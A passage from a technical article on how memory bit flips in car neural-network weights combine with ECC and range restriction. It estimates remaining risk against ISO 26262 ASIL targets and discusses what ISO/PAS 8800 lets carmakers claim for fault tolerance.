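The assumptions about bit flips and number formats matter most, because almost all the harmful flips in the tests hit the highest exponent bit and produced an enormous weight. Range restriction works well against such flips, but it can fail with a different number format or a larger fault.

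The evidence for detection and mitigation also comes from different sets of faults. Only the mitigation tests left out faults in the mantissa bits, and leaving them out made wrong labels about four times as common.

The safety case covers only soft errors. In the DDR4 server data, 28% to 39% of the faults were likely to be transient, so a carmaker would need another argument for the rest. Geissler and colleagues present their arguments as building blocks for more complex safety cases and don't claim that their own case is complete.

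### Adding up the remaining risk

A fuller calculation has to start with the memory's fault rate and follow each type of error through all the defences:

remaining risk = sum over error types of (fault rate × share that ECC misses × chance of a wrong output despite range restriction × chance that later checks miss it).

Each share or chance applies only to errors of that type that got through the previous defence. **The values below are illustrative and don't describe a real car.**

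| Error type | Fault rate | ECC misses | Wrong output despite range restriction | Later checks miss | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-bit | 560 FIT | 0% | 0.1% | 10% | 0 FIT |
| Multi-bit | 160 FIT | 28.5% | 5% | 10% | 0.2 FIT |
| All-zero read | 40 FIT | 100% | 50% | 10% | 2.0 FIT |
| Addressing error | 40 FIT | 100% | 50% | 10% | 2.0 FIT |
| **Total** | **800 FIT** | | | | **4.2 FIT** |

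The total of 800 FIT assumes eight chips at 100 FIT each, close to the higher of the two server rates. The 70% share of single-bit errors is Buch's estimate, and the 28.5% comes from his formula for the common (72,64) code. The 0.1% matches the worst single-flip result for zeroing in the classifier tests. The split of the other 240 FIT and the remaining percentages are guesses.

The result is just above the 4 FIT that the memory might be allowed at ASIL B or C, and ten times the 0.4 FIT for ASIL D. All-zero reads and addressing errors cause about 95% of the remaining risk, though they make up 10% of the faults. Single-bit errors, which are 70% of the faults, add nothing to it.

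The next table changes one unknown at a time. Where possible, the ranges come from published results, but some are also guesses.

| Unknown | Range | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Total fault rate | 577 to 2,298 FIT | 3.0 to 12 FIT |
| All-zero reads and addressing errors as a share of all faults | 3.9% to 15% | 1.9 to 6.2 FIT |
| Chance of a wrong output after a multi-bit error | 1% to 50% | 4.0 to 6.3 FIT |
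| Chance of a wrong output after an all-zero read or addressing error | 5% to 100% | 0.6 to 8.2 FIT |
| Chance that later checks miss a wrong output | 1% to 55% | 0.4 to 23 FIT |

The last factor, the share of disruptive errors that the checks miss, affects the result most because it multiplies every row and is poorly known. Its upper value of 55% comes from simulated OpenPilot drives with two flipped bits in one of the 50 most important weights. Of those drives, 22.7% had a hazard and 18.3% ended with the driver taking over, which gives 55% if no drive had both. The same calculation for random weights gives 11%. The lower value of 1% assumes a second computer with its own memory and a different network.

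The choice of error-correcting code can change the result more than any of these unknowns. If the carmaker used the (272,256) code, included the address in the check bits and inverted two of those bits, ECC would flag all-zero reads as errors and miss only about 0.42% of multi-bit and addressing errors. The remaining risk would fall from 4.2 to about 0.01 FIT.

However, the formula leaves out errors that ECC reports but can't repair. These need another term:

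rate of reported errors × chance that the fallback fails.

With the common code, ECC would report about 114 FIT of errors. If the fallback failed in 1% of cases, failed fallbacks would add 1.1 FIT and bring the total risk to 5.4 FIT. With the stronger code, reported errors would rise to 239 FIT and failed fallbacks to 2.4 FIT, almost all of the remaining risk. The stronger code would therefore roughly halve the total risk, although it would reduce the risk from silent errors by a factor of about 350.

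The example also assumes that every fault affects the weights. A fault may instead corrupt program code or the list of tracked objects, which range restriction does not protect.

### Why can't one multiply the average success rates?

Multiplying averages is tempting because the published figures look so good. In the example, ECC misses 15.7% of all faults. Zeroing leaves wrong labels in at most 0.1% of the images after a single flip, and later checks are assumed to miss 10% of wrong outputs. Multiplying these gives

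800 FIT × 15.7% × 0.1% × 10% ≈ 0.013 FIT.

This would easily meet the ASIL D budget, but it is over 300 times lower than the 4.2 FIT in the table.

Most of the difference comes from using the 0.1%, which applies to single-bit flips. ECC would already have repaired those in a stored weight. Averaged over all the faults in the example, the chance of a wrong output is 6.1%, about 60 times as high.

Even the corrected average gives a result that is too low, because the defences aren't independent. If m is the share that ECC misses and w is the chance of a wrong output despite range restriction, then

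average of (m × w) = average of m × average of w + covariance of m and w.

The covariance is positive when errors that are more likely to get past ECC are also more likely to get past range restriction. In the example, multiplying the two averages gives about 1%, but the average of the products is 5.3%, which explains the remaining factor of 5.5.

The likely cause is that all-zero reads and many addressing errors pass both defences' checks. This is an inference from how they work, since no published study appears to have tested these two errors on a network with both ECC and range restriction.

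The closest evidence comes from Asgari Khoshouyeh and colleagues, who criticise existing protection for having high overhead or failing against large multi-bit errors. Their own software code reduces speed by an average of 3% and increases memory use by 15.71%, and it corrects far more of these errors than other software methods. This supports the view that faults too large for ordinary ECC are also difficult for other defences, but it doesn't settle what happens when memory returns zeros or the wrong row.

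The evidence that two layers depend on each other is stronger within ECC itself. *COMET* points out that miscorrections on the chip let some double errors pass SEC-DED undetected. Multiplying the layers' success rates would predict no such errors, because SEC-DED on its own detects all double errors.

Range restriction may also make the later checks less effective. OpenPilot's planner often rejected absurd outputs, and clipping could turn an absurd path into one that is wrong but plausible. There was no sign of a similar effect in the ResNet-50 classifier, where range restriction made both undefined values and wrong labels rarer. Nobody appears to have looked for it in a complete driving system.

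Designing the two defences together avoids some of these problems. RangeGuard, by Ko and colleagues, uses the check bits to protect the approximate size of each value. It can handle more than 64 flipped bits in a 256-bit block, while conventional codes with the same 16 check bits can correct at most 8. A carmaker could then measure one coverage figure for each error type instead of multiplying two. But RangeGuard restores only an approximate weight, so the carmaker would still have to show that the network tolerates the approximation. RangeGuard also doesn't detect addressing errors.

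### What may a carmaker claim for errors that the network tolerates?

Under ISO 26262, only faults that can cause a hazard count as dangerous, so a network's fault tolerance could improve the hardware metrics in two ways. A carmaker could argue that certain faults are safe because they never change how the car drives. Or it could count range restriction as a safety mechanism and claim diagnostic coverage for it. It would then also have to include, as latent faults, any faults that disable the mechanism, such as a flipped bit that raises one of the bounds.

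Engineers need numbers to support either claim. According to the engineering magazine New Electronics, ISO 26262 requires a quantitative analysis of automotive chips, called an FMEDA (failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis). It lists how each part can fail, how often each failure occurs and what share of those failures the safety mechanisms catch. Engineers must then show that the chip has enough protection. SemiWiki, a trade publication, notes that this is hard for AI chips, because a neural network gives statistical results and the link between a random bit flip and a wrong output isn't obvious.

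In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), a specification for AI in cars. It covers random hardware errors in AI elements and gives the trained model as an example of such an element, so a memory fault that changes a network's weights seems to be within its scope.

The safety company UL explains that the specification handles malfunctions by adapting parts 4, 6 and 8 of ISO 26262, which cover the system, the software and supporting processes. The numerical targets for hardware are in part 5, which UL doesn't list, so they presumably apply unchanged.

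According to ISO's August 2024 draft, the specification sets no detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because AI has too many uses in cars and the technology changes too quickly. The carmaker instead has to write an assurance argument for each project. It can't cite a standard percentage for a network's fault tolerance, so it has to supply its own evidence.

This work might not get done. The British standards body BSI published a worked example of the specification for a network that recognises traffic signs. It assumes that hardware failures are "addressed elsewhere". That is reasonable for an example about the network's other weaknesses. But if the hardware team in turn relied on the network to tolerate faults, neither team would have shown that the car is safe.

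The requirements below follow partly from the draft and partly from the weaknesses in the existing experiments. A convincing claim would need:

- **Realistic faults.** Engineers should inject the errors that get past the car's own ECC, including zeros and wrong rows, instead of single flips that ECC repairs.
- **The final system.** The tests should use the network, number format and computer that will be in the car. The draft has a section on demonstrating safety in the "target execution environment".
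- **Effects on the vehicle.** A wrong label doesn't show whether the car would crash. Hegde and colleagues developed a method called TIARA that injects faults into the network and uses a commercial driving simulator to estimate what the vehicle would do. It works in two stages to save computing time.
- **New tests after updates.** Retraining can change which bits are critical. The draft includes re-validation and re-approval after retraining.

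### Should the network's tolerance count at all?

In their safety case, Geissler and colleagues treat range restriction as a way to detect and mitigate faults, and TIARA is based on the similar idea that a fault matters only if it affects the vehicle. The main argument for this view is that most bit flips do no harm, so a calculation that counts them all exaggerates the danger and might lead a carmaker to spend money protecting bits that barely matter. Stricter hardware checks also produce more reported errors, each of which may force the car to stop.

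Others want the hardware to meet its targets without relying on the network. In *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms*, Grosse, Hampton and colleagues describe the standard's metrics as evidence that the hardware adequately prevents or controls random failures. Buch likewise calculates the coverage of memory codes without considering how the data are used. His results are easier to reuse because a code's coverage stays the same when the carmaker retrains the network or stores other data in the memory.

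Fleet size also strengthens the case for strong hardware protection. New Electronics warns that faults could occur daily in a large fleet. At the example's 800 FIT, a million cars that each run 400 hours a year would have about 320 memory faults a year, or nearly one a day.

The measured tolerance may also be too low for the strictest targets. SemiWiki reports that in a simulation called SiFI-AI, 2% to 8% of transient faults in an AI accelerator caused errors. It comments that this confirms the networks' resilience but isn't acceptable for functional safety in many applications. If an assessor counted the other 92% to 98% of faults as safe, that would meet the 90% single-point target for ASIL B, but not the 99% target for ASIL D. The simulation didn't test DRAM faults, so this comparison is only rough.

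How much a carmaker has to rely on fault tolerance depends on the hardware. The table uses the example's rates to show the largest share of silent errors that could be harmful without exceeding the memory's budget. The last column gives the number of randomly chosen faults that would have to be tested, and all found harmless, to show with 95% confidence that the share is within this limit.

| Code | Silent errors after ECC | Target for the memory | Share that may be harmful | Tests without a failure |
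|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common (72,64) code | 126 FIT | 4 FIT (ASIL B or C) | 3.2% | about 93 |
| Common (72,64) code | 126 FIT | 0.4 FIT (ASIL D) | 0.32% | about 940 |
| (272,256) code with address and zero protection | 0.84 FIT | 4 FIT (ASIL B or C) | 100% | none |
| (272,256) code with address and zero protection | 0.84 FIT | 0.4 FIT (ASIL D) | 48% | 5 |

These numbers are minimums, because each fault would need testing in many driving situations. With the common code, almost two thirds of the silent errors in the example are all-zero reads or addressing errors. If half of those cause wrong outputs, as the example assumes, a long series of harmless results would depend almost entirely on the later checks. With the stronger code, the carmaker needs no credit for tolerance at ASIL B or C and only a modest amount at ASIL D.

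Tolerance could still help with reported errors, which are the larger problem once the code is strong. If the network can drive safely for a few frames with one block of weights set to zero, the computer has time to reload that block from flash, and the car doesn't need to stop. The carmaker would have to test this too, but the tests would be easier to design because the location of the missing block is known.
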